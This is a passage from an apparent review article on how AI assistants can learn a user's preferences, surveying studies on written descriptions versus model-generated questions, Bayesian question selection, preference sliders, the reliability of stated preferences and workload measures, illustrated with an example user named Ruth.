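
Ruth could also tell the assistant about the font joke, if she thinks of it, and that one sentence could replace dozens of comparisons. Several experiments have tested how much people leave out when they describe what they want, and whether questions from a language model help them.

### Five minutes of writing, labelling or answering

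In the broadest comparison, Li and colleagues gave 388 people five minutes each to convey their preferences to GPT-4. Each person used one method in one of three domains. GPT-4 then had to predict which online articles the person would want to read, when they would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text they would accept as valid email addresses.

| Method | What the participant did | Domains |
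|---|---|---|
| Written description | Wrote a paragraph about their preferences | All three |
| Random labels | Said whether they would read articles drawn at random from a news collection | Articles |
| Varied labels | Did the same with articles drawn in turn from 15 groups of similar ones | Articles |
| Generated cases | Judged cases that GPT-4 invented, such as an imaginary article | All three |
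| Yes-or-no questions | Answered questions such as whether they enjoy reading about health | All three |
| Open questions | Answered questions such as what their hobbies are and why | All three |

Li and colleagues call the last three methods generative active task elicitation, or GATE. In each, GPT-4 read the person's earlier answers before it wrote the next question or case. Li and colleagues also tried free conversation, but they report that the model repeated itself or got sidetracked by the latest reply.

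The labels are judgements of texts that somebody else wrote, so the experiment doesn't compare descriptions with demonstrations. In the DITTO study, which did compare them, participants' own prompts won nearly as often as few-shot prompting.

After the five minutes, participants judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that they would say yes to each. The score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, so a wrong prediction scored lower the more confident it was. An estimate of 0.8, for example, scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if the person said no.

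The researchers calculated this score at the end of each minute from what the person had written so far, subtracted the score GPT-4 got with no information about the person, and measured the area under the resulting curve. This measure favors methods that raise the score sooner. Suppose two methods both raise the average probability from 0.55 to 0.65, one after the first minute and the other after the fourth. Over five minutes, the area is 4 × 0.10 = 0.4 for the first method and 1 × 0.10 = 0.1 for the second.

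GATE did better than no information in every domain, but for email addresses the improvement was significant only with generated cases. For articles, GATE also did significantly better than both kinds of labelling, and open questions did best.

The advantage over written descriptions was less consistent. By the researchers' count, GATE methods scored higher than descriptions in 7 of 10 settings on the area measure and in 6 of 10 on the final score. Yes-or-no questions scored higher in all three domains, but the study had too few participants to establish a difference for the bread question. In the version Li and colleagues published in 2025, open questions significantly beat descriptions for articles and email addresses but only matched them for bread. A single principle, such as "only if somebody is starving", may decide most of the bread cases, which would make a description hard to improve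 on. With 19 to 31 people per method in each domain, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest difference.

Participants rated mental demand from 1 to 7, using a question from the NASA-TLX. They found the GATE methods no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no. Participants who had answered the questions judged the test cases much like those who had written descriptions, so the questions didn't seem to change what people wanted.

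### Newer models and longer interviews

Li and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Later work suggests that models can usually follow a stated preference, but that getting people to state one is harder. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), assistants wrote summaries for simulated users. When these users volunteered comments instead of only answering questions, success rates often approached 100%. In *LLMREI* (2025), a language model conducted interviews to find out what a piece of software should do. The better of its two versions drew out 61% of the requirements fully and another 13% partly, and missed about a quarter.

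Longer interviews don't necessarily solve this. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), 46 adults spent about an hour typing answers to a language model's questions. The model asked ten questions about different areas of their psychology, then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. They also responded to 25 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their responses.

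GPT-5 scored 40.0% with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common response among the other participants scored 40.7%. For 26 participants, the researchers also replaced the tailored follow-ups with four fixed questions, which made no significant difference (39.4% against 40.2%). But the interviews did help GPT-5 identify participants' self-reported personality types, raising the share it got right with two guesses from 33% to 54%.

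Su and colleagues then had another model look for the cause of 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interview was about the person in general, whereas the GATE questions were about the specific decisions GPT-4 had to predict. Ruth's assistant would probably learn more from five minutes of questions about her emails than from an hour of questions about her character.

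### Calculating which question to ask

With GATE, the language model decides for itself what to ask. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, introduced OPEN, which calculates the most informative question instead. It works like this for news articles:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article is about science, and ranks them by likely importance.
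2. The system sets up a probability distribution over the weights that the person might give these features. Every weight is centred on zero at first, with a wider spread for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. It considers comparisons between pairs of options with two features each, and selects the one that should reduce its uncertainty most.
4. GPT-4 turns this comparison into a question and invents an example article for each option.
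5. The person answers, and the system updates the distribution with Bayes' rule. It then returns to step 3.

The quantity that step 3 maximises is the expected information gain of a question *q*:

EIG(*q*) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | *y*, *q*)]

Here θ stands for the weights, *y* for the person's answer and H for uncertainty in bits. The answer isn't known in advance, so E averages over the possible answers according to the system's estimated probability of each.

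Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that Ruth prefers brief emails but has no idea whether she prefers them warm or cool. Suppose also that a draft with the quality she prefers is worth 2 points more to her, so that with β = 1 she picks it 88% of the time. On average, comparing two drafts that differ only in length would yield 0.19 bits of information, and comparing two that differ only in warmth would yield 0.47 bits, so the assistant asks about warmth. If she picks the warm draft, the probability that she prefers warmth rises from 50% to 88%, and a second question about warmth would yield only 0.21 bits. The assistant should then ask about something new, such as formality.

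The exact calculation is impractical with ten weights, so OPEN keeps a large sample of possible sets of weights. After each answer, it gives more influence to the sets that fit the answer and draws a new sample around them.

Handa and colleagues tested several versions with about 40 people each. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. The complete system predicted these choices best. When the system predicted from its estimated weights, the comparisons it had calculated also led to better predictions than those GPT-4 wrote unaided. When GPT-4 predicted from the conversation instead, open questions worked far better than either kind of comparison. An informative comparison is therefore of limited use if the model can't weigh the answer properly. GPT-4 often couldn't in 2024, though newer models may do better.

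Participants found OPEN's questions no more demanding than the others. Without the wording from step 4, people had to interpret the bare list of features themselves. The predictions were then significantly worse, and one participant was "thoroughly confused".

OPEN can only learn about the ten features it starts with, so it would miss any preference that depends on something else. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang et al. (2025) chose questions by simulating possible answers with a language model, and applied this method to opinion polls and student assessment.

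### What people leave out of a description

People tend to overestimate how complete their descriptions are. Li and colleagues asked participants, before and after they saw the test cases, to rate from 1 to 7 how well their description covered their preferences. The average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for preferences about articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for those about stealing bread.

Answering questions can create the same false impression. In the experiment by Handa and colleagues, people thought that the comparisons GPT-4 wrote unaided had covered their preferences well. They rated the coverage significantly lower after seeing the test cases, and predictions based on their answers were no more accurate than with other methods. Ruth's feeling that an assistant has questioned her thoroughly is therefore poor evidence that it knows what she wants.

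An incomplete description of a preference can do more harm than no description. One participant in the GATE experiment wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". The participant had presumably listed the endings that came to mind, and nothing in the description showed GPT-4 that the list was incomplete. Across participants who described valid email addresses, GPT-4 did slightly worse with the description than with no information, though this may be chance. Ruth could make the same mistake by writing "never more than 80 words" while thinking only of invoice reminders, and then get a condolence message limited to 80 words.

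Vague words cause a different problem, as people who typed "polite" in Yao and colleagues' study found. If Ruth asks for "short" emails, she may mean 40 words or 120. Even precise words rarely convey how much one quality matters compared with another. If she asks for "short and friendly" emails, we still don't know how many extra words a friendly opening is worth to her. When Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the ten features by importance, the rankings predicted their choices poorly, and less well than the weights OPEN had learned from their comparisons.

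People may write better descriptions after looking at cases. In an experiment reported in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 people without programming experience first marked 100 YouTube comments as keep or remove. They then built a personal comment filter by labelling more comments, by writing keyword rules and by writing prompts for GPT-4, with 15 minutes for each method. While writing rules or prompts, they could see which comments the filter removed.

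Prompts generally produced the best filters, mainly because these filters caught more of the unwanted comments. But they often stopped improving within the first five minutes, and some participants then added wrongly classified comments to their prompts as examples. GPT-4 interpreted the prompts, while the labels were used to train a much simpler program, so some of the prompts' advantage may come from the better model.

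Participants didn't always find prompts easiest, though. Wang and colleagues report that prompts suited general, fairly well-defined preferences, while rules suited specific topics. People found labelling easiest when they could recognise what bothered them but couldn't define it.

### Preferences people recognise but don't think to mention

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool for people in this last situation. The tool has a language model write 30 versions of a text for the same request and records the model's internal activity for each. A statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds up to three main ways in which the versions differ. A second model compares texts from opposite ends of each difference and names the difference, for example "Formality". Each named difference appears as a slider next to the draft. Moving a slider changes the first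 model's internal activity in that direction while it rewrites the text. Ruth would see what could vary in her email before having to describe what she wants.

Sixteen people revised five drafts with DimSteer and the same five with ordinary prompts. Before they saw DimSteer's sliders, they wrote down what they wanted to change. Afterwards, all 16 agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt, and one was neutral.

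In some cases, a slider only gave people a better word for what they already wanted. One person wanted "more seriousness" in a workplace message and recognised "Formality" as what they meant. Another wanted a description of a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, and chose a slider called "Dissonance", saying "I couldn't think of how to describe it".

The sliders also reduced effort. The median rating of mental demand fell from 5 to 2 on a seven-point scale, and the average time per draft fell from 5.7 to 3.2 minutes, while people felt about equally successful with both methods. But eight people would rather use the sliders for their own writing, and eight would rather use prompts. Those who preferred prompts liked being free to explain exactly what they wanted. Several people wanted to use both, which DimSteer normally allows, but the experimenters had told them to rely on the sliders.

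This is good evidence that people endorse changes they hadn't mentioned, but weaker evidence that they already wanted them. Seeing a slider marked "Enthusiasm" may make someone want more enthusiasm. The participants also had to judge in hindsight what they would have thought of, and nobody tested whether sliders with names from another source would have worked as well. In a small follow-up, eight other people compared the names of DimSteer's sliders with names that GPT-5.6 Luna suggested for the same texts. They found similar shares useful (81% of DimSteer's names and 84% of GPT-5.6 Luna's), but rated 29% of DimSteer's names as both useful and unexpected, compared with 17% of GPT-5.6 Luna's.

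### Less checking after clarifying questions

An assistant's question can improve its answer and also change how carefully the person reads it. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. Every decision had three parts, each with one firm requirement and one open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves.

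The assistant asked half the participants about two of the three preferences and then followed their answers. It asked the other half nothing, and the researchers' software picked the preferences at random. Everyone received one correct answer and two that broke a single requirement, such as a plan for self-installation with a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | After two questions |
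|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers in which people named the error | 38% | 30% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last. The questions reduced how often people asked for changes based on their preferences, from 19% of answers to 11%. But they also made participants more likely to accept both correct and faulty answers. The gap between the two acceptance rates barely changed, from 22 percentage points without questions to 24 with them.

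People who got questions from the assistant accepted more faulty answers than people who got none, mostly when the error was in a part that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the error was in one of these parts and 43% when it was in the remaining part, which is close to the 39% among people who got no questions. They also named the error less often when it was in a part they had discussed (23% against 37%).

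Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations that their experiment can't separate. Discussing a topic may make it feel settled, or people may read a passage less critically because it matches the wish they just expressed. Participants who got questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher.

Participants might have checked more carefully if the decisions had affected them. The errors were also relatively easy to find, because each contradicted a requirement listed on the screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed a factual error.

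Suppose Ruth's assistant asks whether she wants to let a client pay in instalments, and then drafts an email that offers this but gives the wrong due date. She may well send it without noticing the mistake. An assistant that treats an unedited draft as a success, as CIPHER does, would then learn from the draft as if it were correct. Her acceptance of a draft is therefore weaker evidence that it was right if the assistant has just asked her about it.

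### Letting people correct what a system has inferred

A system can infer a description of Ruth's preferences from her choices and let her correct it, instead of asking her to write one. If she picks a draft that is shorter, warmer and less formal than the alternative, any of these qualities could be the reason. The system might tell her that she seems to like warm, informal emails, and she could delete "informal".

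In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) present a method for learning a person's preferences. A language model first writes reasons for choosing each option in many sample pairs, then condenses them into ten or fifteen named dimensions. For moral dilemmas, these include privacy and respect for tradition; for films, they include emotional depth and humour. The model then judges which options have more of each quality. The system represents each option as a long list of numbers, and it uses these judgements to find each dimension in that list. It can then learn one weight for each named dimension instead of thousands of weights with no clear meaning.

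After each choice, the system displays three inferences about the person. In one version, people confirm or remove each inference. In the other, they can change its strength on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The system then looks for the weights θ that minimise

−Σ log P(choice | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is small when the weights explain the person's choices well, and the second penalizes extreme weights. In the third, θ̄ is the profile based on the person's corrections, and μ determines how strongly the system follows it. At μ = 0, the system ignores the corrections.

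Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Everyone made 20 choices, and the system predicted each one from the others. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| What the researchers added | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of the same number of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Confirming or removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
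| Changing the strength of inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The last two rows show the effect of adding corrections to a system that already used named dimensions. All the differences are significant except the small loss. The gains depend on settings such as μ, which the researchers tuned after the experiment and checked on participants they hadn't used for the tuning. During the experiment, the system had followed the corrections too closely. Corrections helped most after only a few choices, and less as choices accumulated.

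In both versions and both domains, people preferred the profile that included their corrections to one based on choices alone, and they rated its predictions as more accurate. They did so even for the film profiles in which they could only confirm or remove inferences, although these predicted their choices no better than the profiles based on choices alone. People may have liked them partly because they recognised their own corrections. So even if Ruth approves of a profile, it still needs to be tested on new emails.

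The researchers tested the method with people only on dilemmas and films, not on responses by language models, which are closer to Ruth's emails. The fifteen dimensions they generated for those responses, including conciseness and clarity, captured about 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for the ten dimensions used for dilemmas and for films. A short list of named qualities may therefore miss much of what distinguishes one email from another, including whatever Ruth cares about most.

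## Studies of whether people's stated preferences are stable and match their choices

A system that learns a person's preferences from their answers needs those answers to be reliable. Researchers test this by asking the same person the same question twice, checking whether different people give the same answer, or comparing a person's stated reasons with their choices.

Agreement between people matters little for an assistant that serves one person, such as Ruth, so the other two tests are more relevant to her. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them picked the same report 71.4% of the time. Their disagreement limits how well a model with a single set of preferences can satisfy all of them. But if Ruth always prefers the brisk draft and her business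 partner always prefers the warm one, an assistant could learn each person's preferences perfectly even though the two never agree.

### The same question three days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one reply in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers.

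| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Share | Implied accuracy of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats the changes as random slips, like those β describes. If Ruth picks the reply she really prefers with probability *p* each time, her two answers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For *p* = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the overall rate in the table. So even a system with an exact model of these people's preferences could have predicted only about 80% of their answers.

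This estimate may be too low, because the researchers counted a switch to the answer "about the same" as a disagreement. It may also be too high, since some people probably remembered their answers from three days earlier. With only ten people, the gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance, though we would expect such a gap if people make more mistakes when two options are close.

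The researchers responded by keeping only the strong preferences, which left 291 of the 673 answers in which someone preferred one reply. Their model then predicted 72.8% of these correctly, which is about how often the ten people repeated their own strong preferences. An assistant that treated Ruth's answers this way would discard more than half of them. It could instead keep the slight preferences and give them less weight. By the figures in the table, a strong preference provides about twice as much evidence as a slight one.

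Asking again also helps. If each answer is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right about 90% of the time, but Ruth has to answer three times as many questions. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) cites early work in which only 60% of users gave an item the same rating as before, and having people rate old items again improved recommendations by about 5%. Ruth wouldn't have to look at the same drafts twice, because she could show her preference for warmth again by comparing any two drafts that differ mainly in warmth.

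Careless reading probably doesn't explain all of the instability. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people's judgements of how similar two replies were stayed highly stable after a long delay, even with the replies in the opposite order. Saying how alike two texts are may be easier than saying which one you like, although different people did the two tasks.

### Different scores for similar prompts

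Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in other researchers' data. In one dataset, PRISM, people had scored language models' replies on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find near-identical prompts that the same person had dealt with more than once, and counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

They chose 15 as the threshold because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores, and they regard anything larger as more than ordinary noise. But if the differences follow a bell curve around zero, about a third of them will exceed one standard deviation however careful people are. A stricter threshold of two standard deviations, calculated separately for each person, still flagged 21% of pairs in PRISM, but that check included prompts that were less alike.

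A bigger problem is that similar prompts can justify different scores, because participants were scoring the replies, and even the same prompt can get a good reply on one occasion and a poor one on another. Of the 136 conflicting pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, only 65 had identical replies, and only 44 of those had replies from the same model. It's also unclear how common conflicts are. They make up 20% of pairs in the main analysis (136 of 683) but 55% in an appendix (24,138 of 43,933) at the same level of similarity.

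The 44 exact repeats are the best evidence of real inconsistency. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference, mostly because the text was a greeting or a plain fact, with nothing to have a preference about. But the researchers selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so they don't show how often people score identical replies consistently.

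In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs of these requests equivalent. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. Here too, the people rating the requests may not have seen them as equivalent. Two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 80 and 65, so the wording apparently made one seem worse to many people. Two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives' education both averaged 6, and 89% of people rated them within 15 points of each other.

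The same difficulty would arise with Ruth. Two of her invoice reminders may look nearly identical to software, even though one is for a client who forgot and the other is for a client who has ignored three reminders. If she rates the same draft 5 out of 5 for one and 2 out of 5 for the other, an assistant that dismisses the difference as noise will miss a distinction she cares about.

### Ratings against comparisons

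Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts and 50 paintings in each of three categories. The experts rated qualities such as composition and brush technique from 1 to 5, and also compared the same paintings in pairs.

The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). *W* was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons produced more agreement than ratings in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

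This result measures agreement between experts, but it is also indirect evidence about each expert, because individuals' random errors make their rankings less alike. Differences in strictness can't explain the result on their own, since a strict expert and a lenient one can still rank the paintings in the same order. Part of the explanation may be that rating 50 paintings with only five possible scores produces many ties.

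The comparisons also took far more answers, since an expert made 612 comparisons but gave only 50 ratings for each quality. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the numbers of judgements were equal, so the extra answers don't explain all of that advantage. Still, Ruth would be unlikely to make 612 comparisons to put 50 emails in order.

Comparisons also can't show whether the better option is any good. If Ruth prefers draft A to draft B, she may still not want to send either. Zhao and colleagues therefore used comparisons to rank the paintings, and set the scale using ratings that the experts closely agreed on. An assistant could rely mostly on comparisons and occasionally ask Ruth whether a draft is good enough to send.

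A system that learns from both choices and ratings should allow for the two to conflict sometimes. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which people chose option A over option B but rated B higher on a scale.

### How training and wording change the answers

People also answer differently depending on what they think the question is about. Knox and colleagues found that people's comparisons fit regret better than summed reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) later tried to change which of these measures people use, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

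Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle gains and loses points as it moves across a grid. One group of ten then learned to judge a stretch of a route by the points collected along it. A second group of ten learned to also consider where the stretch left the vehicle, which in this game is equivalent to judging by regret. A third group of ten got no such training. Everyone then compared the same 50 pairs of routes.

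Each trained group's answers fit the theory it had learned significantly better than the untrained group's answers did (p < 0.01 for both). All three groups knew the same scoring rule, so people with the same goal answered differently depending on their training.

The wording of the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people significantly towards counting points. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" made no significant difference, perhaps because people's answers were already close to those based on regret. Each of these groups had only nine people.

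The experiment shows that a system can misread careful answers. Ruth might consistently pick one draft when asked "Which draft do you prefer?" and another when asked "Which draft is more likely to get the invoice paid?" The experiment doesn't show anyone changing their mind, because it compared different people, and it isn't surprising that people follow instructions they have just practised.

Training can help if it brings people's answers closer to what the system assumes. When the system assumed regret, it learned near-optimal behaviour more often from people trained to use regret than from untrained people. But training people to count points made the learned behaviour worse. Regret training also failed to change people's answers in a second game with different rules, though the researchers suspect that the participants were tired by then. Ruth is unlikely to take a training course before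 comparing emails.

### Preferences that people form while answering

Ghafouri and colleagues relate this kind of instability to the psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 argument that people often have no complete ranking of their options in mind and construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations stand out at that moment. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) notes that a rating can change with the question, the person's mood, the reference points provided and the time since the experience.

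One person in PRISM gave a score of 87 to a neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, and later gave the same reply 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply seemed balanced to the person one time and evasive the other. Neither score is wrong, and averaging them would describe a moderate opinion that the person may never have held.

A preference formed on the spot can still be worth learning if the person forms it the same way each time. Ruth may have no general view on how formal emails should be, yet cut the same stiff phrase whenever she sees it. The assistant should therefore ask her about drafts she is about to send, because she will then have in mind the considerations that matter when she uses the assistant. She also writes emails every day, so her preferences about them are probably more settled than anyone's opinion of a chatbot's greeting.

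### Knowing what you like without knowing why

Even someone who chooses consistently may be wrong about her reasons. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their best-known experiment, people judged four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they explained their choices by describing differences in the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

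Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found something similar with text. Fifty people picked the better of two AI replies and then explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants reported only 9% of these 200 swaps. One person, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected reply as "specific and accurate", although it says that Lucifer is a planet.

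These participants had no stake in the texts and couldn't see the two replies together when they explained their choice. Some explanations fit the reply they had originally chosen, so a few people may have partly remembered it. According to Wu, people in earlier experiments noticed between a third and a half of the swaps when the topic was their own moral views. Ruth would presumably notice if an assistant swapped her condolence message for one she had rejected.

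Wu also cites experiments in which a swap changed people's later choices. Any assistant that shows people a profile of their preferences risks a similar effect, because someone who reads that she likes informal emails may start choosing them.

### Self-reports and choices about help with email

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested how well people know their own preferences in a setting close to Ruth's. They wrote 16 scenarios in which a project manager gets a request. Each request was urgent or not, took much or little effort to answer, came from a more or less important person, and was routine or new. Fifty people each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the one in each pair for which they would rather have an AI draft the reply. Afterwards they ranked the four factors by importance.

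Participants ranked urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06. But across the 16 scenarios, urgency had almost no correlation with how often people wanted help, while effort had a correlation of 0.597. People also mentioned urgency most when explaining individual choices (20% of explanations), and it came up more often in their answers at the end (66%).

Lai and colleagues then compared three simple rules for predicting the 750 choices. Each rule gives the four factors fixed weights and picks the scenario with the higher total.

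| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Self-reports | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The difference between the last two rules is statistically significant but amounts to only 27 of the 750 choices. Always guessing the more common answer was right 55.2% of the time, so none of the rules predicted much. Lai and colleagues write that the rule based on self-reports did worse than "naive baselines", but it did worse only than equal weights.

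The 61.3% is probably somewhat too high as well. Lai and colleagues derived that rule's weights from all 750 choices and then scored the rule on the same choices, and they don't describe a separate test. They did test their machine-learning models on choices held back from training, and the best model reached 60.5%. Its lead over the rule based on self-reports is smaller but still significant, so the gap doesn't come entirely from reusing the data.

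The self-reports were also closer to the truth than the table suggests. Effort had an average rank of 2.18, almost the same as urgency, yet the rule gives urgency a third more weight. The rule also applies the same weights to everyone. Even if a participant correctly ranked effort first, the rule predicted her choices with weights that put urgency first, so the test can't show how well a person's own ranking would predict their choices.

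The scenarios may also have obscured an effect of urgency. One urgent, low-effort request was to resend a set of slides, and another needed only a quick yes or no. An AI draft saves almost no time on either, however soon the reply is due. Urgency might matter more for emails that take some work to write.

Lai and colleagues conclude that assistants should learn from behaviour instead of asking people what they want. But their participants' choices were also explicit feedback, because the researchers asked them to play a project manager at a large technology company and choose between imaginary emails. The study therefore suggests that answers about specific cases predict other such answers slightly better than general statements do. It doesn't show what people do in their own inboxes, where clicks and stated wishes can differ for other reasons.

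### When people do know their reasons

Other evidence is much more favorable to self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained each participant's choices.

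The average correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. Leaving out people who had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, lowered these figures only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Decision scientists who read a description of the studies of homes had predicted 0.44 on average.

The researchers tested whether people were just inferring their reasons from their own choices by showing those choices to other participants and paying them for accurate guesses. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. People therefore seem to know something about their reasons that their choices don't reveal to an outsider.

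Several differences could explain why Morris and colleagues found so much more self-knowledge than Lai and colleagues did. Morris and colleagues compared each person's report with that person's own choices, and they had 100 choices per person instead of 15. They listed every attribute openly, while Lai and colleagues worked theirs into short stories. They also told people in advance to pay attention to how they chose.

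Ruth may describe her own taste less accurately than the participants described their preferences for homes, because her emails don't come with a list of nine attributes and she isn't watching herself choose. An assistant could make her task more like theirs by naming a few qualities and asking her about those. It would still have to check her answers against her choices, because the participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no trait that Morris and colleagues measured predicted who would be accurate.

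People can also predict their reactions without explaining them. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), members of the film site MovieLens guessed how they would rate particular films. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with 355 ratings they gave at least 30 days later, compared with 0.55 and 0.44 for two recommendation systems. Members also ranked films more accurately than the systems did, but that advantage disappeared after months had passed. So if Ruth looks at a draft and says she would be happy to send it, her answer may be more trustworthy than her explanation of why.

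### Whether Ruth would write the same email twice

Demonstrations avoid the problem of introspection, because Ruth can write an email without explaining it. But they can still be unstable, because what she writes may depend on her mood, the message she is answering and how much time she has, just as her ratings do.

The equivalent of the three-day test would be for Ruth to answer the same message again some weeks later, without seeing her first reply. The writing studies described so far instead compared different texts by the same person. In Gupta and Ishihara's data, the difference in style between two reviews by the same Amazon reviewer was more than half the difference between two reviews by different people, even though these reviewers were unusually consistent and all the texts were product reviews. Ruth's invoice reminders and thank-you notes may well differ more from each other.

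A person's choices can differ from one occasion to the next because their preference depends on the context or because they vary at random. If Ruth always writes long emails to old clients and short ones to new clients, her preference is stable but depends on the audience, and the assistant should learn both versions. If her emails to the same client vary in length for no particular reason, the assistant should learn the average.

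In this example, which uses invented numbers, the lengths of her emails to any one kind of reader have a standard deviation of 20 words, and the typical lengths for different kinds of reader have a standard deviation of 30 words. The table shows the typical error when an assistant uses the average length of her emails to one kind of reader.

| Emails to one kind of reader | Error for the same kind | Error for another kind |
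|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 words | 44 words |
| 30 | 4 words | 43 words |

Twenty-seven more emails greatly improve the estimate of the right email length for the same readers, but hardly change it for others. A single email to a different kind of reader would improve the estimate for that kind more, because even one email is typically within 20 words of the right length.

Ruth's sent folder can help separate the two causes without any extra work from her. It probably contains dozens of invoice reminders to similar clients in similar circumstances, and the differences between them give a rough estimate of how much her writing varies when the occasion stays the same. This estimate will be too low if she usually copies the last reminder and changes the date, so the assistant should first remove passages she has obviously pasted.

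## Measured workload when people demonstrate, compare or describe

Answering a question twice, correcting a profile or writing a new sample would all take Ruth time. Researchers have measured this burden mainly by giving people questionnaires, timing them and counting their edits.

### What the measures capture and miss

In NASA-TLX, the most popular workload questionnaire, people rate six aspects of a task they have just finished. Three are demands on the person (mental demand, physical demand and time pressure), and three describe the person's experience of the task (effort, frustration and performance), according to *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research. Most researchers now simply average the six ratings, often on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher means a heavier load.

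The average score can hide differences between kinds of effort. Guiding a robot's arm may tire the muscles but take little thought, while judging two similar videos may take more thought but little physical effort, and both could score 30. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) reports a warning from Kosch and colleagues that a combined score may obscure the individual factors behind the workload. The wording of the questions also affects what is measured. The physical demand item covers whole-body effort, so *Just Like This* (2026), an experiment that required sustained use of the hands, added a separate question about tired arms and hands.

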